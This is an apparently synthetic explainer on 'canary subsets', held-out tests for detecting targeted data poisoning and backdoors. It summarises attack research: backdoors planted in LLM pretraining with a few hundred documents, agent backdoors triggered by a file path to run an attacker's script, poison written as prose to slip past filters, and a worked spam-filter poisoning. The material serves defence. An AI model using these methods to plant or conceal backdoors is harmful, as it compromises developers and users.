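# Canary subsets: held-out tests for targeted data poisoning

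## Targeted data poisoning and why average test scores miss it

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes or adds training examples so that the trained machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wants. A canary subset is a group of held-back examples that such an attack would probably affect. After training, the defender, meaning whoever trains or audits the model, checks for an attack by looking at how the model handles these examples. Developers already routinely test their models on held-back examples, but a special group is needed because some poisoning leaves almost every ordinary test result unchanged.

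A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the function's outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired ones, such as the right label for a photograph or the next word on a web page. Language models are usually trained in two stages. Pretraining uses an enormous body of text, mostly from the public web, and fine-tuning then uses a much smaller collection to fit the model to a task or teach it to follow instructions. Developers keep some examples out of training and score the model on them to see whether it works on new material. An image classifier's score is typically its accuracy, the percentage of held-out images it labels correctly. A language model's score is often an average over public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers.

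Some poisoning shows up in an average test score. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, calls attacks "indiscriminate" if they aim to raise a model's error rate on ordinary inputs. For *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), Halder, Dey and Pehlevan pretrained language models on text with a known fraction of corrupted tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and trained a matching clean model. They tested both on clean held-out text and measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions of the next token get worse. The relative increase in perplexity, $\Delta$, roughly followed a power law, $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned fraction of the data and $C$ and $a$ are fitted constants that vary with model size and length of training. More poison therefore worsens the average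 score, and a held-out test can detect it. However, the damage fades at low doses, and Halder and colleagues used larger poison fractions than researchers who study hidden attacks.

Targeted poisoning is meant to make a model misbehave only on the attacker's target, which may be an input, a task or a topic, and to leave its other behaviour intact. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. A filter that blocked everything would be useless and its owner would notice, so the retailer has a practical reason to leave other emails unaffected.

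### Three forms of targeted poisoning

The narrowest form of targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a single input. Shafahi and colleagues took a pretrained image network and retrained only its final layer, on 1,800 photographs, to tell dogs from fish. They added one extra image to the training set. It looked like an ordinary dog to a person and was correctly labelled "dog", but tiny changes to its pixels had moved the network's internal representation of it close to that of one particular fish. After retraining, the network labelled that fish a dog. They repeated the experiment with 1,099 different targets, both dogs and fish, and it worked every time. This was an easy setting for the attacker, since the final layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images. When they retrained every layer of a different network, they needed about 50 poisoned images per target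 and reached success rates of up to 60%.

A backdoor is learned misbehaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a visual pattern, a style of writing or a situation. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) presents a street-sign classifier that misclassified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a sticker on them, such as a yellow Post-it note. On signs without the sticker, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The usual measure of such an attack is the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, the targeted inputs are those with the trigger.

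Poisoning can bias a model on a whole task without a separate trigger, because the task itself acts as the trigger. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) mixed 10 poisoned examples into 1,000 clean ones and got language models to include a chosen year, animal, place or name in their poems.

Cinà and colleagues use "targeted" only for attacks on specific unmodified inputs and list backdoors separately. A wider sense that includes backdoors is more useful for testing, because a backdoor also leaves ordinary performance intact. In the *BadNets* scenario, the attacker has to preserve that performance, because the customer who sent the training work to an outside company scores the returned model on a private held-out set and accepts it only if accuracy reaches an agreed level.

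### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose an attacker wants an image classifier to misclassify one photograph, and the classifier's test set has 10,000 images. If the photograph is in the test set, the attack adds one error and lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, say from 95.00% to 94.99%; otherwise, accuracy does not change. Random sampling of the test images gives a 95% score a standard error of about 0.22 percentage points, more than twenty times the effect of the attack.

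More generally, let $q$ be the share of test inputs that the attack affects and $s$ the attack success rate on them. If the model would otherwise have answered those inputs correctly, and if each success for the attacker counts as an error, then

$$\text{drop in accuracy} = q \times s.$$

For the single photograph, $q$ is 1/10,000 and $s$ is 1. For a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in the test set, $q$ is zero, so the drop is zero even if the backdoor always works. Collecting a bigger test set from the same source does not help, because $q$ stays about the same. Task-level bias can go undetected even when $q$ is large, because the scoring may not count it as an error. For example, the scoring may accept a poem that mentions Guatemala for no reason, and a multiple-choice benchmark does not include poems at all.

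Experiments support this. In the dog-and-fish study, accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, or about two of the 1,099 test images, one of which would be the target itself.

The gap between ordinary and triggered behaviour can be far wider in a language model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% poison, then turned them into agents that carry out requests by typing commands into a computer. The trigger, a file path containing the word "anthropic", was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it. They gave the largest model 32 attempts at each triggered request, and for 92.7% of the requests at least one attempt contained the malicious command. The command never appeared in response to a standard set of clean requests.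 After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%, so a defender could not have detected the poisoning from these averages.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported similar results in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, where they tested a backdoored model with 6.9 billion parameters on eight benchmarks. The largest change was a drop of one percentage point on a test of logical reasoning, and their own rerun of the clean model on that test differed from its published score by 1.5 points. Benchmarks can also miss harm that needs no trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors,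 yet matched clean models on the benchmarks routinely used to evaluate medical language models.

The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to raise $q$. If the attack affects every test item, the score drops by the full attack success rate. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies poison planted in public discussion text to make a model favour one entity over a rival, and its test questions cover only those entities. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the preference for the favoured entity rose from 55.3% to 58.3% when 0.001% of the tokens were poison, and to 73.9% at 0.1%. In a general benchmark, a three-point shift on a handful of questions would be too small to notice. However, the researchers could choose these questions because they knew which entities the poison targeted.

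### How little poison is enough

Poisoning even 0.001% of a training set with hundreds of billions of tokens means poisoning millions of tokens. If an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, larger models would be harder to poison because their training sets are larger. In what was then the largest pretraining experiment on poisoning, Souly and colleagues tested whether attackers do need a fixed percentage.

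The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the amount of data, which brought the total to 24 configurations. They ran each configuration three times, producing 72 models. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of normal text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. This was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

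To test for it, they had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Gibberish has high perplexity, and an increase of more than 50 already meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, made up 0.00016% of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data.

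Fine-tuning showed a similar pattern. Souly and colleagues taught OpenAI's commercial model GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after a trigger. Whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to push the attack success rate above 80%.

The study does not establish 250 as a general threshold. Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, and none of the models had more than 13 billion parameters. Anthropic, which carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says in its summary that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The study also did not put the poisoned models through the full fine-tuning that developers apply before release. In a smaller experiment on the German-switching backdoor, further training on German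 questions with English answers brought the attack success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo and close to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. However, that training directly targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who does not know what the attacker planted cannot count on doing the same.

In later work, backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining survived entirely clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful actions). But the lowest dose they used was 2,500 documents, ten times the headline number, and its effect was weak. With a rare string of punctuation marks as the trigger, the model produced the malicious command for 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each, in a single training run.

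The evidence on model size is also mixed. With the file-path trigger, the success rate in Hu and colleagues' experiments rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew. In the propaganda study, models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept under 15% of the planted bias after instruction tuning, while a model with 65 million kept about 40%. A rule tied to a specific string may fade at a different rate than a diffuse preference, but nobody has compared the two directly.

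### Why filtering does not replace testing

Defenders can also screen the data for poison before training, but this is hard because an attack needs so few documents. Suppose an attacker plants 2,500 documents and the gibberish result applies. A filter that catches 90% of them leaves 250, which is enough for the attack to work. To leave only 100, the filter has to catch 96% of them in a corpus of billions of documents, almost all of them harmless.

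Poisoned examples can also look normal. A human reviewer who checks the altered dog photograph sees a dog with the label "dog". A filter that rates each training example by its effect on overall accuracy misses it too, because overall accuracy barely changes. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing their poison. One imitated transcripts of an agent obeying the trigger, which a filter might recognise by their format. The other stated the rule in ordinary technical prose, such as a passing remark in a programmer's note about a routine fix. In the largest model, the prose version, which is harder to filter, had a success rate of 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for the transcripts. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report poisoned fine-tuning data that survived all 11 data-level defences they tried, and they recommend auditing the trained model as well.

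Defenders who download a model and adapt it usually can't filter the data it was originally trained on, because they don't have that data.

Filtering is still worth doing. When Hu and colleagues cut the dose of poison by a factor of 200, the success rate of their punctuation trigger fell from 20.0% to 1.4%, so even a filter that misses some poison can make an attack much less effective. They put more emphasis on checking an agent's commands before running them. This works whatever the trigger is, but only when the misbehaviour takes the form of a command that someone can recognise and block, so it wouldn't catch a slanted medical answer.

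Testing the trained model measures its behaviour directly, regardless of which documents got through or how innocent they looked. The attacker also has to choose the poison before the defender examines the data and the model, which Anthropic gives as a reason to think that poisoning somewhat favours the defence. But the defender benefits from this order only by testing the right inputs, out of all those a user might type.

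## What a canary subset is and how it differs from other canaries

A canary subset is a set of held-out inputs that the defender guesses a data poisoning attack would target. The term is not established. Researchers who run such tests usually report how a model behaves on held-out target inputs without using the term, and "canary" more often means something else in machine learning.

### The parts of the test

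Each canary is a held-out input, such as an email, a photograph or a question, paired with a description of correct behaviour. For a classifier, this description is a label; for a language model, it may be a range of acceptable answers or a condition, such as not running a script from an unknown address. Unlike an ordinary test item, each canary also comes with a reason to think an attack would affect it, for instance that somebody would profit if the model got it wrong. The quality of these reasons determines the coverage, which is the probability that the canary subset includes inputs the attack affects.

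Clean models make mistakes too, so the defender needs a reference model for comparison. This is a model that the defender believes to be unpoisoned, such as the base model before fine-tuning. Finally, there has to be a rule for raising an alarm. Let $f$ be the newly trained model, $f_0$ the reference model, and $k(f)$ the number of canaries on which $f$ behaves incorrectly. A simple rule is to raise the alarm when

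$$k(f) - k(f_0) \ge t,$$

where the defender fixes $t$ before seeing any results. A low $t$ increases the false-alarm rate, which is the probability that an unpoisoned model fails the test. A high $t$ lets weaker attacks through, and choosing between them is a statistical problem of its own.

### One run, step by step

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues describe an attack in which a contractor tries to stop competing bids from reaching a customer. The contractor sends the customer spam full of words that those bids will probably contain, such as the names of competing companies, their products and their employees. The customer's filter regularly retrains on incoming mail, with these messages correctly labelled as spam, and learns to treat the words as signs of spam.

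The filter they attacked, SpamBayes, gives each word $w$ a raw score of

$$\frac{p_w}{p_w + h_w},$$

where $p_w$ is the share of spam messages in the training data that contain $w$, and $h_w$ is the same share for legitimate messages. It smooths these scores and combines the most telling ones into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, messages up to 0.15 count as legitimate and messages above 0.9 as spam, and the filter marks the rest "unsure".

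Suppose a city purchasing office retrains such a filter every Sunday on 5,000 messages, half of them spam, and that a supplier called Northgate regularly bids for its contracts. A canary test could go like this:

1. The office finds 60 genuine Northgate messages in its archive. It sets 20 aside as canaries and leaves 40 in the training data. Its reason for choosing them is that a competitor would gain if Northgate's bids disappeared.
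2. It defines correct behaviour as the label "legitimate". "Unsure" counts as a failure, because users may rarely open the folder where such messages end up.
3. It runs last Sunday's filter, the reference model, on the canaries. The filter gets 19 right and marks one "unsure".
4. It decides to raise the alarm if the new filter fails on at least three more canaries than the old one.
5. During the week, a competitor sends 300 spam messages that mention Northgate, and the office retrains the filter with them included. Before, the name occurred in 40 legitimate messages and no spam, so its raw score was 0. Now it occurs in 300 of 2,800 spam messages (10.7%) and 40 of 2,500 legitimate ones (1.6%), so the score is $10.7 / (10.7 + 1.6)$, or about 0.87. Other words from Northgate's bids go the same way.
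6. The new filter marks 12 of the 20 canaries as spam or "unsure". That is 11 more than before, so the office keeps the old filter in service and searches the week's mail.

An ordinary test set of 1,000 messages, two of them from Northgate, would have shown about one extra error, or 0.1 percentage points.

The 12 failures are invented but plausible. Nelson and colleagues also used 300 attack emails against a 5,000-message inbox. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the target email, the classification changed for 60% of the 20 targets. They attacked each target separately, so the figure does not directly apply to 20 messages from one sender. However, bids that follow a common template would be easier to attack together.

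Holding out too many messages can make the model easier to attack. With 40 of the 60 messages left in training, a single attack email would give the word "Northgate" a raw score of about 0.02. If the office had held out all 60, the same email would give it a raw score of 1. The reference model also needs to predate the attack. If the competitor had started weeks earlier, last Sunday's filter would already be poisoned, and the office would need an older one.

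### Four other tools that use similar examples

Three of the tools in this table have little to do with catching an attacker, and the other detects poisoned data at an earlier stage.

| | Does it go into training? | Who chooses or plants it? | What does a positive result mean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary subset | No | The defender | The model misbehaves on a likely target more than the reference model does |
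| Privacy canary | Yes | A privacy auditor | The model memorised the planted example |
| Benchmark canary string | It should not | The makers of a benchmark | The model trained on some text that contains the string |
| Planted secret prompt | The prompt does not, but poison that teaches the response does | The owner of a dataset | The model trained on that dataset |
| Verified reference set | Sometimes | The defender | A particular training example is probably poison |

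Privacy canaries measure memorisation. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) took the name from the canary in a coal mine. They inserted a made-up secret, such as "The random number is 281265017", into a model's training text. Then they ranked that sentence against the same sentence with every other possible number, by the probability the model assigned to each. If the planted secret ranks $r$-th among $|R|$ possibilities, its exposure is $\log_2|R| - \log_2 r$. A nine-digit number has an exposure of about 30 bits if it ranks first and 1 bit if it ranks in the middle, where one would expect it without memorisation. High exposure means the model memorised the planted sentence, but it does not show whether some other training example has changed the model's behaviour.

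*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (Boglioni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual privacy audit, in which the auditor inserts a random subset of the canaries into the training data and tries to tell from the finished model which ones went in. A privacy researcher could easily take "canary subset" to mean the examples that the model did train on. Some poisoning research also uses "canary" for training data. In *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022), the canary is a six-digit secret in the training data, and the attacker uses poison to extract it. Adding 64 poisoned sentences reduced the median number of guesses needed from 9,018 to 230.

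A privacy audit can miss a real leak if its canaries are hard to detect. *OptiFluence* (2026) therefore uses mathematical optimisation to design canaries that are as detectable as possible. On four image datasets, auditors could detect these canaries almost perfectly, far more reliably than hand-made ones such as mislabelled images. Canaries can also influence one another. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on canaries that each appeared twice and found no sign of memorisation. When they mixed such canaries with others that appeared up to 64 times, the ones that appeared twice showed signs of memorisation. Held-out canaries cannot influence one another in this way because the model never trains on them.

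Benchmark canary strings mark files, and models are not scored on them. BIG-bench (2022), a large collection of tests for language models, introduced a unique string of characters so that developers could search their data for it and leave out any text that contained it. *SGAnalog* (2026), a circuit-design benchmark, still puts the BIG-bench string in every circuit file it releases, but this cannot protect the original designs, which were already public.

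A model that reproduces a benchmark's canary string has probably trained on text that contains it, which may be a test file or only a blog post about the benchmark. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that canary strings work only if developers cooperate. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it drops documents with such strings from the training data. According to the blog post *reasons to care about canary strings*, Google relies on other ways of finding benchmark text, and both Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro can reproduce the BIG-bench string.

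A defender can use this idea to protect a canary subset. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, attaches its string to public files and to every item of a private test set. If a model reproduces the string but its developers never had access to the public files, the private set has leaked.

Planted secret prompts are the canaries most similar to a canary subset. Dataset owners use this form of targeted poisoning, which has a harmless target, to prove that somebody trained on their data. In *Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El Mhamdi, 2025), the owner pairs images unlike anything in the dataset with random labels, then subtly alters the dataset so that a model trained on it gives those images those labels. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to text. The owner picks a random prompt and a random response, then optimises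 poisoned passages so that training on them moves the model's parameters in roughly the same direction as training on the prompt and response would.

Less than 0.005% of the training tokens had to be poison. A model that never trained on the data has a probability of $\ell/V$ of placing a given secret token among its $\ell$ most likely next tokens, where $V$ is its vocabulary size. With $\ell = 20$ and $V = 49{,}136$, the probability of doing this by chance for all four one-token responses is $(20/49{,}136)^4$, or about $3 \times 10^{-14}$.

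As with a canary subset, the dataset owner tests the model on an input that was never in training to find out what training did to it. But the dataset owner planted the effect and knows exactly which response to look for, as does a defender who plants a backdoor to see whether a detection pipeline would catch it. A defender using a canary subset knows only the right answer and doesn't know whether anyone has planted anything. The poison in *Winter Soldier* shares no word sequences with the secret, so a defender who searches the training data for the wording of the canaries could miss an attack on those canaries.

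Verified reference sets help clean the data before the final training run. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 clean images per class. It trains a model on the suspect data and rebuilds the model's internal representation of each training image as a mixture of the clean images from the same class. It then looks for patterns that the mixtures fail to reproduce and that many images share, since a common trigger should leave such a pattern. On each of three image datasets, SCR caught on average more than 99.5% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) compares training images with a small set of known poisons and known clean examples. Against attacks on single images, it found at least 480 of 500 poisons.

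Like any filter, these methods need access to the training data. They also need reliable judgements about whether anyone has tampered with an example, which are hard to get. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons that had subtle changes and correct labels. To build a canary subset, a defender only has to know the right answer for each input.

### Two borderline cases

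Suppose a hospital tests a language model on a medical safety benchmark of 500 questions, five of which are about a drug that an attacker has targeted. The poisoned model gets four of the five wrong, which lowers the overall score by 0.8 percentage points. The benchmark is not a canary subset, even though it covers the targeted drug, because nobody selected those five questions as likely to be affected by an attack. The score also averages them with 495 others.

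The hospital's reason for asking the questions doesn't change the model's answers, but it does affect how much they prove. Without a reason to test a particular topic, the hospital would have to search the results for topics with unusually many errors, and such a search often finds one even in a clean model. If a clean model gets 10% of questions wrong at random, and the benchmark has 100 topics with five questions each, there is a 58% chance that at least one topic has three or more errors. For a single topic named in advance, the chance is under 1%. If the hospital picks out the five questions beforehand and compares the model's answers with those of a reference model, the questions do become a canary subset, though a very small one.

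A canary can also get into the training data. If it arrives with the wrong label, because the competitor copied one of Northgate's bids into a spam message, it has become part of the attack. The model should then fail it, so the canary still works as a test. A canary that leaks with its correct answer is more harmful, because the model may pass by recalling that answer and still misbehave on the inputs the canary represents.

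Recall can account for nearly all of a test score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let models keep writing after they had answered a benchmark question and checked whether they wrote out other questions from the same test. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the problems in the programming test HumanEval, along with their reference solutions. Its score on that test fell from 100% to 3.66% when leaked problems earned no credit. The lower figure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those problems anyway.

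The harm also depends on the type of model. SpamBayes counts words, so it cannot memorise a whole message. If all 20 canaries had leaked into the purchasing office's training data as legitimate mail, the score for "Northgate" after the attack would have been 0.82 instead of 0.87. Apart from the effect of words found only in the leaked messages, the leak would help every Northgate email equally, so the canaries would still represent the others fairly well. A large neural network can memorise individual examples, and a leaked canary may then be much easier for it to classify than a new message from the same sender.

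Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that keeping the file private stops only copies of the test items themselves from leaking. A model may still have trained on the items' source documents or on very similar items, and an agent with internet access may look up the answer during the test. Prior knowledge of the source material inflates a benchmark score, because a benchmark measures ability. A canary test looks for a change in behaviour, so some overlap with the training data is harmless and even necessary, because a failure is informative only if a clean model would have known the right answer. The overlap becomes a problem when it makes the canaries easier than the inputs they represent.

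A defender who finds a leaked canary should drop it and write a new one, but searches do not find every leak. Anthropic searched for exact matches, near matches and canary strings, yet rephrased questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, stayed in the training data of Claude Opus 4.5 along with their solutions. In one transcript, the model made a mistake in its working and then gave the sum of 27,903 and 32,768 as 237, which is the correct answer to the competition question.

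## What a failed or passed canary test shows

When the purchasing office's new filter got 11 more canaries wrong than the old one, the office suspected poisoning and searched its mail. If the filter had got all 20 right, the office would have put it into service. Either result shows only how one model handled 20 messages, so both decisions rest on assumptions that can fail. A defender who puts rough numbers on those assumptions can calculate how much a result should change the probability of poisoning.

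### From a failure to poisoning

The argument from a failed test to an attack has four premises:

1. The model's behaviour on the canaries was really wrong.
2. A clean model would probably have got them right.
3. Something in the new training data made the difference.
4. An attacker put it there.

A model can fail a canary by answering correctly, because the answer key can be mistaken or out of date. Suppose a hospital writes a canary about the recommended dose of a drug, the recommendation changes, and the next model learns the new dose from recent text. That model fails for giving the correct dose. The old model still passes because its answer matches the outdated key, so comparing the two makes the false alarm look more convincing. With free-text answers, the scorer can also make mistakes. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins et al., 2025) measured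 how often fine-tuned models complied with 440 harmful requests, using another language model as the scorer. The scorer's agreement with human annotators was 81% on Cohen's kappa, a scale that discounts agreement by chance. A person should read the failed canaries before anyone draws conclusions from them.

A clean model's ordinary errors also vary from one training run to the next. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models on two instruction datasets, five times for each combination, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, two runs complied with 73% and 82% of the harmful requests, a gap of about 40 requests. Randomness in generating the answers probably contributed to the gap. If the first run had been the reference model for the second, the second would have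 appeared damaged, although both had trained on the same clean data.

Harmless data can also cause a real and lasting change. In all of these experiments, fine-tuning made the models substantially more compliant than the base model, even though the researchers used versions of the datasets without safety-related questions. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports a similar loss of safety after training on mathematics, sentiment and code data, and *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports one after training on harmless audio. When Fraser and colleagues trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, the effect was much smaller, so the content or format of the new answers seems to be the main cause. This kind of false alarm is the hardest to rule out because the failures are real and come from the new data.

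Harmful data doesn't prove malice either. An employee who keeps marking Northgate's newsletters as spam unintentionally does, on a small scale, what the competitor did on purpose. To find out whether particular data caused the failures, the defender can remove it, retrain and run the canaries again. But the model's answers can't show whether somebody planted the data, so the defender has to trace where it came from.

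### From a pass to safety

A defender who infers from a passed canary test that a model is safe must assume that the canaries include inputs an attack would affect, that a poisoned model would misbehave on at least one of them, and that someone would notice the misbehavior.

An audit is more likely to miss poisoning when it doesn't test the targeted task. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) tested an audit on 108 language models poisoned to insert chosen content when doing one particular task. For each model, the audit picked the three of 141 candidate tasks on which the fine-tuned model's predictions differed most from the base model's. It then searched the answers for words or phrases that recurred in the fine-tuned model's output but never appeared in the base model's. It flagged 57 of the 108 models. When the researchers removed the targeted task from the candidates,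 it flagged eight, and only because those attacks had spilled over into other tasks.

Even with good coverage, canaries can miss an attack if it is weak or if they lack its trigger. When Sun and colleagues gave the search the correct task, it caught 49 of the 53 attacks that worked in at least 60% of responses but only 15 of the 55 weaker ones. The search can also miss a strong attack if the output looks normal. One poisoned model put the word "Birds" in 92% of its verses, and the search missed it because the base model sometimes wrote about birds too.

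Even if all three assumptions hold, a pass is evidence against poisoning, not evidence that the model is safe in general. The models that harmless fine-tuning made more compliant, for example, would be unsafe even without poison.

### The detection formula

If the canaries cover the target, and each shows the misbehaviour independently with probability $a$, then all $n$ of them miss it with probability $(1-a)^n$. At least one reveals it with probability

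$$1-(1-a)^n.$$

Multiplying by the coverage, $c$, gives the overall probability of revealing an attack:

$$d = c\,\bigl[1-(1-a)^n\bigr].$$

This assumes that one failed canary is enough to raise an alarm. With $a = 0.7$, one canary reveals a covered attack 70% of the time, two reveal it 91% of the time, and five 99.8%. Adding more canaries then makes almost no difference, and $d$ can never exceed $c$. If the canaries differ in sensitivity, $(1-a)^n$ becomes the product of the terms $(1-a_i)$. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same product to calculate the chance that at least one of many queries produces a rare behaviour.

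Veterinary epidemiologists face a similar problem when they try to show that a country's cattle are free from an infection. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) gives the probability of detecting an infection by testing $n$ animals as $1-(1-p^{*}Se)^n$. Here $p^{*}$ is the lowest prevalence the survey is meant to detect, and $Se$ is the probability that an infected animal tests positive. The paper also recommends testing the animals most likely to be infected, which is the idea behind a canary subset. Unlike a disease, however, an attacker may choose targets to avoid the test.

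Canaries in the same group are rarely independent, because they resemble one another. If five Northgate bids follow one template, all five may fail when the competitor's spam contains the template's wording, and all five may pass when it doesn't. If an attack has a 70% chance of making all five fail and a 30% chance of affecting none, testing all five detects the attack 70% of the time, the same as testing one.

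Most groups probably fall between these extremes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured the effect on a reading test called DROP, where many questions share a passage. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error of the average score about three times as large. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, DROP's 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and its 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. A defender who translates or rewords existing canaries can expect a similar reduction in the effective number of canaries.

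### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are made up. A defender believes there is a 5% chance that someone has poisoned a model, and tests it on five canaries with $c = 0.4$ and $a = 0.7$. The false-alarm rate, $r$, is 2%. The canaries reveal an attack with probability $d = 0.4 \times 0.998 = 0.399$. If they miss the attack, the poisoned model can still fail by accident, just as a clean one can. The total probability that a poisoned model fails is therefore

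$$D = d + (1-d)\,r = 0.399 + 0.601 \times 0.02 = 0.411.$$

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the following results, with $p$ as the initial 5%:

$$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)\,r} = \frac{0.0206}{0.0206 + 0.0190} \approx 52\%,$$

$$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p(1-D)}{p(1-D) + (1-p)(1-r)} = \frac{0.0294}{0.0294 + 0.9310} \approx 3.1\%.$$

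Of 10,000 such models, 500 would be poisoned. About 206 of those would fail the test, along with 190 clean models, so about half of the models that fail would be poisoned. Of the 9,604 models that pass, 294 would be poisoned. A failure raises the probability of poisoning about tenfold, while a pass lowers it by less than half, because the canaries miss about 60% of attacks.

A defender who wants a more reassuring pass can add canaries of the same kind or cover more targets. The table compares the two:

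| Canary subset | Coverage | False-alarm rate | Probability of poisoning after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 canaries in one group | 0.4 | 2% | 3.07% | 52% |
| 50 canaries of the same kind | 0.4 | 2% | 3.06% | 52% |
| 10 canaries in two groups, each covering a different 40% of likely attacks | 0.8 | 4% | 1.05% | 52% |

The 45 extra canaries of the same kind lower the probability by a hundredth of a percentage point. Even that overstates the reduction, because the table keeps the false-alarm rate at 2% although a clean model has 45 more chances to fail. Five canaries for a new target cut the probability to about a third. They also add false alarms, so a failure is no more conclusive than before.

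The results depend heavily on the initial 5% probability of poisoning. Like many researchers, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) score their detection method in *Pick your Poison* on equal numbers of clean and poisoned models. A model from such a collection that failed the canary test above would have a 95% probability of being poisoned. If only one model in 1,000 were poisoned, that probability would be 2%. Nobody has good figures for how often attackers poison real models, so a defender should try several starting probabilities.

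After a failure, testers can try fresh canaries for the same target. If the 190 false alarms happened independently by chance, only about four of those clean models would fail again, compared with 199 of the poisoned ones, so a second failure would raise the probability of poisoning to 98%. If harmless fine-tuning had shifted the models' behaviour on the whole topic, nearly all 190 would fail again and the probability would stay at about one half. More canaries can therefore rule out chance failures, but ruling out a harmless shift requires a different check, such as comparison with a better reference model.

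### When no canary fails

A large canary subset with no failures also puts an upper limit on how often the model misbehaves. Suppose the defender draws 300 prompts at random from a much larger pool and the model handles all of them correctly. If its true rate of misbehaviour on the pool were $u$, this would happen with probability $(1-u)^{300}$. Setting that equal to 5% and solving gives

$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.99\%.$$

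This is the 95% upper limit. If the rate were any higher, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For more than about 30 trials, $3/n$ is a good approximation. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advised surgeons to remember this approximation whenever they read about an operation with no reported complications.

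A limit of 1% still allows a lot of misbehaviour. An event with a true rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of never occurring in 299 trials, according to *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026). At that rate, a service that answers a million requests a day would misbehave on 5,000 of them.

The limit also applies only to the pool that the defender sampled. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants*, a survey of a livestock disease in Georgia and Armenia, excluded unsampled districts from its calculations and restricted its results to the sampled areas. If the trigger never occurs in the defender's pool, the limit does not apply to the backdoor. Canaries that the defender wrote by hand are not a random sample, so for them the limit describes, at best, the kind of input the defender would think of.

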